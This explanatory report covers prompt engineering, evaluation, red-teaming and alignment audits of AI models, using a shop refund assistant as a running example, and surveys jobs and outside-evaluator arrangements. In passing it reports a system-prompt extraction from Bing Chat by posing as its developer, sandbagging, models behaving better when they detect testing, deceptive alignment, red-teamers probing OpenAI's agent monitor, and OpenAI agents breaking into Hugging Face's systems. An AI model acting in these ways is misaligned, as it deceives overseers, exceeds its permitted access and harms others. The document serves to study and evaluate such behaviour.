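# Prompt engineers and AI interrogators: the skills of eliciting and checking what AI models do

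## Prompts, models and the people who question them

Prompt engineering is writing, testing and revising the text, called a prompt, that people give to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, so that the model's output, called a response, meets some need. Other people question models to find out what they can do, or how they behave when a user is rude, dishonest or just unusual. This second group has no common name. "AI interrogator" describes the work fairly well, but it is not an established job title.

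Both kinds of work exist because even the developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have to test a model to learn what it does. Its behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text, not from code they wrote line by line. In *Have you heard of an AI whisperer*, a February 2023 Washington Post report on the new trade, the British programmer Simon Willison contrasted prompting with 20 years of writing software. Code does exactly what its author tells it to do, he said, and "with prompting, you get none of that".

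### How a prompt acts on a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A response of 300 tokens takes 300 such draws. The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

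P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt x affects the output by appearing in every factor. It changes only the text on which the probabilities depend, and leaves the model's weights (the numbers set in training) unchanged.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has written "Your refund has been", and the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.6, "delayed" 0.3 and "refused" 0.1. If ten customers send identical messages, about six will read that their refund has been approved. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice of the next token as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 changes the three probabilities to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At zero, the program always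 takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same response every time.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open model from the Qwen family and got 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts kept diverging from there. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the order of additions depends on the batch size, which varies with traffic. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were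 identical, though the server ran more slowly.

This kind of rounding matters only when the model is uncertain about the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and processors and found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but negligible variation for those near 0 or 1.

How much variation a user would notice between runs depends on what one counts. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times on two small, older models. At temperature 0.7, nearly every repeat had new wording. At zero, the number of distinct answers came to 24% of the runs for one model and 9% for the other. Nicholson counted any change of wording as a different answer, even if the meaning was the same. Success rates can be much steadier. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated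 Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of the same software-testing task on GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. The model succeeded close to 96% of the time in each run, although the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements.

A single response is one sample from the distribution of responses a model could give to the same prompt. If someone edits a prompt and gets a better answer, the improvement may be due to chance rather than the edit.

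### What else shapes the response

A model's training shapes how it responds to a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages. Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a customer's complaint, it may well continue the complaint instead of answering it. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Much of a chatbot's readiness to answer, to follow instructions and to decline some of them comes from this second stage. Since a new version brings new post-training, a prompt that worked on the old version may work differently on the next.

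Most users also never see the whole prompt. A developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. The model receives both as one sequence of text, with markers to show which part is which. Only its training makes it tend to give the developer's part priority, and this can fail. The Washington Post reported that in early 2023 a student in Germany posed as the developer of Microsoft's Bing Chat and got it to print its code name, Sydney, and its confidential rules.

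A model on its own only produces text. To look up an order or pay out money, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory, carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back. Anyone who tests an assistant built this way is testing the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

A grader must also decide whether the result is good. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule in code, or another model with written criteria. It can check the transcript, which is the full record of the exchange, or the outcome. The two can differ, as when an assistant writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. Graders also make mistakes. One of Anthropic's models first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. After Anthropic's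 staff corrected this and other faults and made the scaffold less restrictive, the same model scored 95%.

### One refund assistant, three tasks

In the shop example, the assistant should check the customer's identity, pay refunds of up to $100 and pass anything larger to a member of staff. Three people might type messages to it and seem, to an onlooker, to be doing the same thing.

The prompt engineer steers the assistant's behavior. The first version of the assistant refunds a $240 coat, so the engineer adds a rule to the system prompt, reruns a set of old requests, reads the transcripts and revises. Anthropic gives an example of a test for almost exactly this job, in which code checks that the assistant verified the customer, kept the refund within $100 and sent a confirmation, and a second model judges whether the reply showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The shop needs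 the right result every time, which is a demanding standard. An assistant that handles a request correctly in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of doing so three times in a row.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate this steadiness from accuracy. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An assistant that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while the 75% assistant scores 0.25. Consistency is one of several properties they include in reliability. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

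The second person is eliciting, or trying to find out what the model can do, such as whether it could settle a dispute over three orders, two currencies and a partly used voucher. The tester wants the model at its best, and will try more careful prompts, add a calculator or generate several answers and pick one. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists methods of this kind and calls the work "part science, part craft". Repeated attempts now raise the chance of success. With the same 75% success rate, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%.

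A single success on a test shows that a model has the ability, unless luck or a faulty grader produced the result. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the prompt may have been poor, a tool may have been missing, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better prompts, tools or training would have brought out.

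The third person is checking how often the assistant will issue a $500 refund when a customer pleads, claims to be the manager, or asks for the fifth time. The payment tool works, so the assistant is capable of issuing the refund, and the test measures its propensity to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour and argues that methods for measuring them lag behind those for capabilities. It presents tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of making claims beyond one's knowledge, and finds that they predicted differences in task performance between systems of similar ability. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values.

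Tendencies are hard to check because the ones that matter may be rare. If the assistant breaks the $100 limit in one conversation out of 100, 20 independent test conversations will miss the fault about 82% of the time, while a shop with 10,000 conversations a month should expect about 100 breaches. The test conversations must also resemble real ones, because a model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would with customers.

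Under the formula above, every response depends on a prompt, so nobody can observe what a model does without one. A tester who presses the assistant for ten messages until it breaks a rule has learned something about how it behaves under that pressure, but may not have learned anything about how it behaves with ordinary customers.

### Four kinds of work

Companies and laboratories group these tasks under four headings, which differ in aim, what counts as success and who asks for the work.

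| Work | Aim | What counts as success | Who usually commissions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Get a wanted output | The output meets the need repeatedly | The team that runs the product |
| Evaluation | Measure a stated ability or behaviour | A score that others can interpret, whether high or low | Developers, product teams, government institutes |
| Red-teaming | Find inputs or situations that lead to failure or harm | A real failure, ideally one that the developer can then fix | Mostly developers, with encouragement from governments |
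| Alignment audit | Find out whether a model has hidden or unwanted goals or habits | A correct account of the goal or habit, or good grounds for thinking there is none | Mostly developers and safety researchers |

Prompt engineers mainly steer a model's behavior. Evaluators may measure either what a model can do or what it tends to do. For the refund assistant, a red team would write a forged receipt or a message disguised as an instruction from head office. An auditor would ask a broader question, such as whether the assistant has picked up a habit of telling customers whatever ends the conversation soonest.

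The line between red-teaming and evaluation is not firm. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, that described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Many evaluations would also fit that description. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) puts probing a system "as an adversary would" at the core of the practice, but its relation to evaluation and to security testing remains unsettled.

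Who pays for testing also affects what testers look for. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its major releases since 2022, and in such arrangements the developer both hires the testers and owns the model they test. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have already caused public controversy. A clean red-team result is therefore weak evidence about harms the team was not asked to look for.

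### One job title and one description

"Prompt engineer" has been a job title since about 2022. In December of that year, the San Francisco company Scale AI hired Riley Goodside, whose experiments with GPT-3 had drawn attention online. Within months, The Washington Post found a hospital in Boston and a law firm in London advertising for prompt engineers. The title has never referred to one clearly defined task. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor interviewed an English scholar who had been a prompt engineer on Google's Gemini and who compared the work to grading the errors in a plagiarised school paper, which is closer to what this report calls a grader's job.

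"AI interrogator" has no comparable history as an occupation. Searches for the phrase mostly turn up software that questions people, such as the automated job interviews that Maurer describes in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026). Researchers use "interrogator" for a role in an experiment. This use goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to two hidden players and must decide which one is the machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) also calls its questioners interrogators. Those who reported some knowledge of language models judged more accurately on average, and accuracy rose with the number of games played, though better players may have chosen to play more games.

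In newer work, the interrogator need not be human. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used either a language model or a fixed script of 20 question sequences, one of which opens with a fictitious agent of an "AI Oversight Bureau". *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses "interrogation" for the stage where researchers ask a model about a hidden objective. In the game *RogueAI* (2026), a detective questions two AIs to find the deceitful one. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) borrows most closely from the human profession, adapting police and intelligence interviewing methods to infer whether a model's training data included a particular person or thing. None of these uses refers to a job, and people who question models for a living work as evaluators, red-teamers, auditors or safety researchers.

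The work rests on a claim to skill, whatever the job title, and people have disputed that claim from the start. Goodside described the craft as closing off possibilities until only the wanted text remains. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the same newspaper "It's not a science", and worried that people would overestimate how reliable the results were. They disagreed about steering models, but the dispute also matters to interrogators, who need to know what a prompt contributed to a response before they can tell what the response reveals about the model. The dispute raises the questions of whether skill with prompts reliably changes what models do and whether it reliably reveals what they would do anyway.

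## What job advertisements and employers show

Employers have a practical stake in the dispute over prompting because they decide whether to pay for it. Their hiring shows who does this work and what employers call it. It can't settle the dispute, because a company may pay for a skill that achieves little, or get a useful one at no extra cost from people it hired to do something else.

### A count from April 2025

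Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, found 72 advertisements for prompt engineers among about 20,600 LinkedIn job postings. They collected the postings on 7 April 2025 from 60 countries that rank highly for technological expertise, searching for five exact job titles: prompt engineer, data engineer, data analyst, data scientist and machine learning engineer. The search returned 34,010 records, but international companies often post one job in several countries with small changes of wording. To remove these duplicates, the researchers scored each pair of postings for similar vocabulary, linked pairs that scored above 0.95 out of 1, and kept one posting from each linked group.

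The paper reports 20,662 postings overall, but its counts for the five roles add up to 22,608. Prompt engineers account for about 0.3% of either total, which covers only five data and AI job titles, not all jobs on LinkedIn.

To identify the skills in the postings, Vu and Oppenlaender gave each one to a language model and told it in the prompt that it was an "expert skill extractor". A clustering program then sorted similar phrases into 12 groups of technical skills and eight groups of soft skills. The main results were AI knowledge at 22.8%, communication at 21.9%, prompt design at 18.7% and creative problem-solving at 15.8%.

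These percentages are shares of all the skill mentions in the 72 postings, with technical and soft skills counted separately, so 22.8% doesn't mean that about a quarter of employers wanted AI knowledge. The group names can also mislead. Vu and Oppenlaender take the 18.7% for "Agile & Testing" as a sign that prompt engineers need more testing skill than the other roles, but the most common entry in that group by far is "prompt engineering" itself, with 47 mentions, while A/B testing (comparing two versions of something on real users) has three. "Creative problem-solving" also occurs only three times, compared with 27 for plain "problem-solving" or "problem-solving skills". The counts for individual skills are more informative. The programming language Python has 33 mentions under that name alone, so many of these employers evidently wanted someone who could write code as well as prompts.

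Vu and Oppenlaender opened the first versions of their paper by announcing a new job role, but in the latest version they conclude that prompting is better seen as a skill that people use in many professions. They argue that the case for a dedicated job was strongest when people wrote most prompts by hand, as they still did in April 2025, and that employers rarely created such jobs even then. AI agents have since begun to write and refine prompts, so the two researchers expect fewer of these jobs.

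A one-day search by exact title can't show a trend, and it leaves out freelance work, people already in post and anyone who does the job as an "AI engineer". Its biggest omission is probably advertisements that ask for prompting under another title. In the study's own data, the postings for the four comparison roles mention prompt engineering 285 times, about six times as often as the postings for prompt engineers do. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025), which draws on that company's database of advertisements, counts nearly 6,300 US postings that asked for prompt engineering in 2024, up from 1,400 in 2023.

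### The rise and decline of the title

In the spring and summer of 2023, prompt engineering looked like a lucrative new career. CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (2023) quoted headlines about $300,000 salaries and noted that the World Economic Forum had named it the top new job of the year. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, Anthropic advertised prompt engineering roles at up to $375,000 and did not ask for a technical degree. But in McKinsey's 2023 global survey, only 7% of respondents at organisations using AI reported hiring prompt engineers.

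Job seekers lost interest quickly. On the job site Indeed, searches for the role rose from two per million searches in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fell to between 20 and 30, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated by People Matters. Fore (2025) declared the job title obsolete in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, published in Fortune in May 2025. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told Fore that prompting was still a good skill to have, but "it's not an entire title". Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* cited a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, in which prompt engineer ranked second from bottom among the new roles companies were considering.

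None of this evidence shows how many prompt engineers lost their jobs. Searches measure curiosity, and the Microsoft survey covered plans. It seems more likely that the job was never common than that it became common and then vanished.

In 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that nobody would be doing prompt engineering in five years, because people would just tell a computer what they wanted. In April 2025, Fore reports, he described it as an example "near and dear to his heart" of an entirely new kind of job. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a new kind of job can be short-lived, and his five years are not yet up. Albert Phelps, then a prompt engineer, made a prediction that has held up better. In the World Economic Forum's *Q&A with Albert Phelps* (2023), he expected that nearly everyone would become a prompt engineer at some point, because prompting would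 become part of ordinary work.

### Hiring in 2026

Job advertisements now mostly support Phelps's view. Vinod Chugani's October 2026 round-up for KDnuggets, *The AI Skills That Actually Show Up in Job Postings Right Now*, cites an analysis of more than 360,000 postings from late 2025 to mid-2026. About 7% of them asked for prompt engineering, usually as one requirement among several. Chugani found that employers were not hiring standalone prompt engineers.

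That 7% is probably too high for the job market as a whole. Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, found that a record 4.2% of US postings mentioned AI in any form at the end of 2025. A sample in which 7% of postings mention prompting alone must lean towards office and technical work. Official statistics don't help much, because the US government's standard list of occupations dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

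Other AI job titles have multiplied in the meantime. Indeed Hiring Lab counted 159 US job titles that mentioned AI in 2023 and 822, about one title in 12, in early 2026. "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing title among young workers, according to LinkedIn data in CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. AI engineers build products on top of language models, and employers expect them to test what they build. Of 390 advertisements for AI engineers in another analysis that KDnuggets cites, 56% mentioned evaluation, slightly more than mentioned agents. In jobs like these, the same person may well write and test the prompt for something like the shop's refund assistant.

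Demand for the skill appears to be growing, though the broadest figures include other AI skills. The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories, and Exame's *A morte do "Engenheiro de Prompt"* (2026) reports that jobs requiring specific AI skills grew much faster than the market overall. PwC's category covers machine learning as well as prompt engineering, so prompting may account for little of the growth.

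### Hiring people to check models

Employers hiring people to check models rarely mention prompting in the job title. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was an exception. It advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" in 2024, as Vu and Oppenlaender note. The institute sells no product, so the job presumably involved more elicitation than steering.

The advertisements more often ask for engineers and researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, sought machine learning engineers in May 2024 for a project to measure how well AI can do AI research. In an advertisement that the job board Hunt UK Visa Sponsors reposted, Apollo Research says it evaluates advanced models for others and worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Knowledge of a particular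 field matters too. The outside tests that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered deception, cyberattacks, long stretches of autonomous work and the planning of laboratory experiments, and few people could judge a model's answers in all four.

Funding for this work has grown. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Some of its assignments resemble penetration tests, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems. In one assignment, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses.

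Anthropic has described what it wants from an outside evaluator in more detail than most. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Only expertise is a skill, and Anthropic says it includes being able to notice when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model was pretending to be aligned. This requires judging evidence, which someone who writes excellent prompts could still do badly.

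### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive little more than the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave them early versions of its o3 model and the release candidates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and pressure for closer scrutiny grew. Three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

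Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to longer arrangements. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

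| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
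| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

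Anthropic also plans a middle tier, whose members could publish without approval but would see less than METR does. OpenAI can ask any of its assessors to delay publication.

The rules on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who point out an evaluator's blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.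 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the critics are right that the published terms don't give it to OpenAI's assessors. METR's team at Anthropic comes much closer to having it. Both companies still choose who examines them, and none of the publication rules can fix that.

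These arrangements also change what the job demands. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what OpenAI's assessors may receive, depending on the assessment, including source code, training data and records from monitoring systems. An evaluator who can look up what a model was rewarded for in training, or what it has done inside the company, relies less on asking it clever questions.

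### Certificates

Nobody needs a licence for this work. Vu and Oppenlaender judge that existing computer science and data science degrees offer little or no training in prompt design, which short courses now provide. Vanderbilt University has taught prompt engineering on the online platform Coursera since 2023, Google offers a certificate called Prompting Essentials, and OpenAI announced its own certifications in 2025. The training company Learn Prompting sells a red-teaming certificate for people who check systems. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, offers a credential in AI audit, but it focuses more on how an organisation controls its AI systems than on questioning a model.

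There seems to be no published study of whether people who hold these certificates write better prompts, or find more faults, than people who don't. Researchers could easily test this by giving both groups unfamiliar tasks on the same model, running each prompt several times, and having the results marked by graders who don't know who holds a certificate. Until someone does this, a certificate is evidence only that its holder finished a course. What counts as a qualification no longer matters only to employers, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for qualified evaluation teams.

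## How prompt writers and red-teamers work

A certificate is poor evidence of what the work demands. Better evidence comes from researchers' interviews with prompt writers and red-teamers, logs of employees' prompt edits, and a few teams' descriptions of their own methods. In most of these accounts, people put more effort into finding out what the model does with a prompt than into wording it cleverly.

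### The prompt writer's cycle

Prompt writers have no standard procedure, but practitioners and researchers describe or recommend much the same steps. For the shop's refund assistant, they would go roughly like this:

1. State the requirements. The engineer writes down what the assistant must do, including whatever a human clerk would take for granted. If the limit is $100, may a customer have two refunds of $60 on one order?
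2. Collect test cases. Each case pairs a customer's message with the right result. The engineer puts some of them aside for the last step.
3. Draft the prompt. A first version usually just describes the task, much as one would explain it to a new employee.
4. Run it repeatedly. Each response is only one sample, so every case needs several runs.
5. Read the transcripts. An assistant can pay the right refund after skipping the identity check, and a score based on the payment alone would miss that.
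6. Sort the errors. Five failures may come from one missing rule, two from a payment tool that timed out and one from a mistaken grader. Only the missing rule calls for a new prompt.
7. Change one thing. If the engineer changes two things and the results improve, either could be the cause.
8. Retest. The old cases show whether the edit has broken anything. The held-out cases, which the engineer put aside in step 2, show whether the prompt also works on messages that nobody had in mind while writing it.

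Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers who had built prompts into software. About half had written ten or more such prompts, but they had trouble even stating the requirements. One explained that people can infer what is left unsaid, while a model needs more specific instructions, and that it was hard to guess where the model would go wrong without them. Another estimated that about 80% of the requirements came from observing the model.

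Finding the cause of an error was harder still. A programmer can pause ordinary software and inspect it step by step, but can't do this with a prompt. Several developers tried one change after another until something worked. Five of them asked the model to explain its answers and found this useful, although a model's explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Fixes also caused new errors. When developers added a batch of new rules to a prompt, the model sometimes stopped following the old ones.

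These developers had built up intuitions from experience, but they didn't agree on rules. Nine put worked examples into their prompts, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Some had followed official guides, or their own company's, and seen no benefit. To get simple explanations of code, one developer told the model to write for a sixth grader. The explanations came out long-winded, so the developer added that sixth graders don't much like reading, and the explanations got shorter. Tricks like this may stop working when the model changes. Another developer's team had to rewrite many of its prompts after moving to a slightly different version of its model.

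Liang and colleagues expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved, and current models are far better than the ones these developers used. They expected testing and explicit requirements to remain necessary, because ordinary language is ambiguous however good the model is. A model can't infer the shop's policy on two $60 refunds if the shop has never decided on one.

### What people do in practice

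Few people follow the whole cycle. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues gave ten people without AI expertise a tool for building chatbots through prompts. The participants improvised and tested little, even though the tool supported systematic testing. They often gave up on a potentially good prompt after a single failure. One response is too small a sample to judge a prompt by, even with today's better models.

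Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, used logs from an internal IBM platform rather than interviews, which depend on memory, or experiments, in which participants know they are being watched. They analysed 57 editing sessions from August and September 2023, containing 1,523 edits. The median session lasted 39 minutes, and the median time between submissions was 32 seconds, including the model's response time. That leaves little time to read a response, let alone sort errors.

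Most of the edits were small, but people often changed several things together. About 22% of edits altered more than one part of the prompt, and about one in five came with a change of model or settings, so the writer could not know which change had made the difference. Eleven percent of edits undid or redid an earlier one, which also suggests guesswork. The share rose to 40% for edits to instructions about what the model should do when it doesn't know the answer, compared with 8% or 9% for edits to the description of the task.

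People edited the context more than any other part of the prompt, meaning the examples, documents and questions that accompany the instructions. Desmond and Brachman found this surprising, but the platform's design probably explains some of it. The platform added each response to the prompt, so anyone who continued a conversation was also editing the context. So was anyone who swapped in a new document to test whether the instructions still worked. The sample also leans towards heavy editing, because the researchers selected sessions of at least 20 prompts in which people kept changing the text. The logs are anonymous, so they can't show whether experienced writers work differently.

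Testing was still fairly informal in early 2025, when van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people building products on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). The interviewees' methods ranged from "vibe checks", or quick impressions of a few outputs, to company-wide procedures. Some had collected plenty of data on failures but didn't know what to fix, because they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, in the search that supplied documents to the model, or in the model itself. The paper also cites a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their products.

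Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models, rather than bad practice. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes how users similarly try a model on personal prompts and judge the responses by their own criteria, and proposes a way to make this more systematic. The defence is partly right, because reading outputs is how people discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count. But nobody can tell from a quick look at a few outputs whether a prompt fails 15% of the time or 8%.

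Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, tried to combine close reading with systematic tests. They first interviewed five practitioners, one of whom had spent two months only adjusting prompts before the team settled for what it had. They then built a tool that proposes awkward cases. When a response is bad, the user explains what is wrong with it, and the tool generates similar cases for the user to label and adds them to a growing test set. In a study with 16 people, participants wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one, and the model's behaviour came closer to what they wanted.

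A test set built from past failures is good for checking that old faults haven't returned, but it gives a poor estimate of how often customers will meet a fault. It contains too many awkward cases, and the writer has revised the prompt to pass them. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls the usual practice "manual overfitting", in which the writer adjusts a prompt until it works on a handful of visible inputs and never tries it on others. One of Liang and colleagues' developers found that a prompt that had seemed really good was terrible on a new set of inputs.

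### Standards that shift during grading

The cycle also assumes that the engineer can recognise a bad response, which is harder than it sounds. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants marked responses as good or bad, and a tool used their marks to choose automatic checks that would grade the rest. Many participants changed their minds about what counted as good as they worked, which the researchers call criteria drift. People discover the criteria they need for grading through the grading itself.

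Participants sometimes added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad response, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing one to suit what the model did. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two others began by rejecting any response that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often responses failed this test, both wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns.

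Adding a criterion usually means the grader has learned something. Relaxing one is riskier, because the score goes up while the outputs stay the same. Suppose the shop's engineer starts by requiring the assistant to give a reason whenever it refuses a refund, and after reading 40 curt refusals decides politeness is enough. That may be sensible, but scores from before and after the change can't be compared. The engineer would have to regrade the old responses, preferably without knowing which prompt produced them. One participant in the study instead kept marking responses as bad, despite no longer thinking they were, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

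Handing the grading to another model doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to tell that model what to look for and check its decisions. One developer in Liang and colleagues' study estimated that about 10% of failed tests were really mistakes by the grading model. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study rated how well the automatic checks matched their own grades, giving scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. That study shows that criteria drift happens to people who build such systems for a living, but it can't show how common the drift is, because it had only nine participants and most of them had not chosen the task.

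### Nine failures against five

Suppose the engineer has now settled the criteria and tests two versions of the prompt, each on 60 old requests. Prompt A fails on 9 (15%) and prompt B on 5 (8.3%), so B seems to have removed almost half of the failures.

The standard error indicates how much a difference like this would typically vary if the engineer repeated the test with fresh requests. For two separate sets of 60 requests, it is:

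√(0.15 × 0.85 / 60 + 0.083 × 0.917 / 60) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points

The 6.7-point difference is about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good prompts would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four. B may well be better, but this test is weak evidence for it.

Some requests are difficult for any prompt, and A may just have received more of them. Running both prompts on the same 60 requests removes that luck, and the comparison then depends only on the requests where one prompt fails and the other succeeds. Suppose both prompts fail the same four requests, A alone fails another five, and B alone fails one. The standard error of the difference in failure rates drops from 5.8 points to 4.0, but with only six disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and six tosses split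 five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. There are still too few disagreements to tell which prompt is better.

If the proportions stayed the same across 240 shared requests, 20 would fail only with prompt A and four only with prompt B. Equally good prompts would produce a split that uneven only about once in 650 tests. Running the original 60 requests four times each would show how consistently each prompt handles them, but it would not replace the larger set, because those 60 might still be unlike the requests customers send next month.

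After an afternoon of editing, the engineer probably has more than two versions. If there are ten, each with a true failure rate of 15%, and their failures are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one fails five or fewer of the 60 requests. The engineer would naturally keep that one. The chance is lower if the versions tend to fail on the same requests, but the best score still makes the chosen version look better than it is. Held-out cases help reveal this because a version that was lucky on the first requests is unlikely to be equally lucky on new ones.

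Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether an edit has done damage. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineers, recommends regression testing, in which a team reruns old tests after every change to check that nothing has got worse. But if the assistant handled a request correctly in ten runs out of ten before an edit and in nine out of ten after it, the drop could be due to the edit or to chance. The paper treats how to judge such a result as an open research problem. A team has to decide how much variation it will accept, and it should accept less when the assistant is paying out money than when it is choosing a greeting.

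### Red-teaming as organised work

A failure count gives every failure the same weight. Prompt B's five failures could include a $900 refund to a stranger, while prompt A's nine could all be omitted apologies. Red-teamers look for failures like the refund, and finding one can matter more than a good average.

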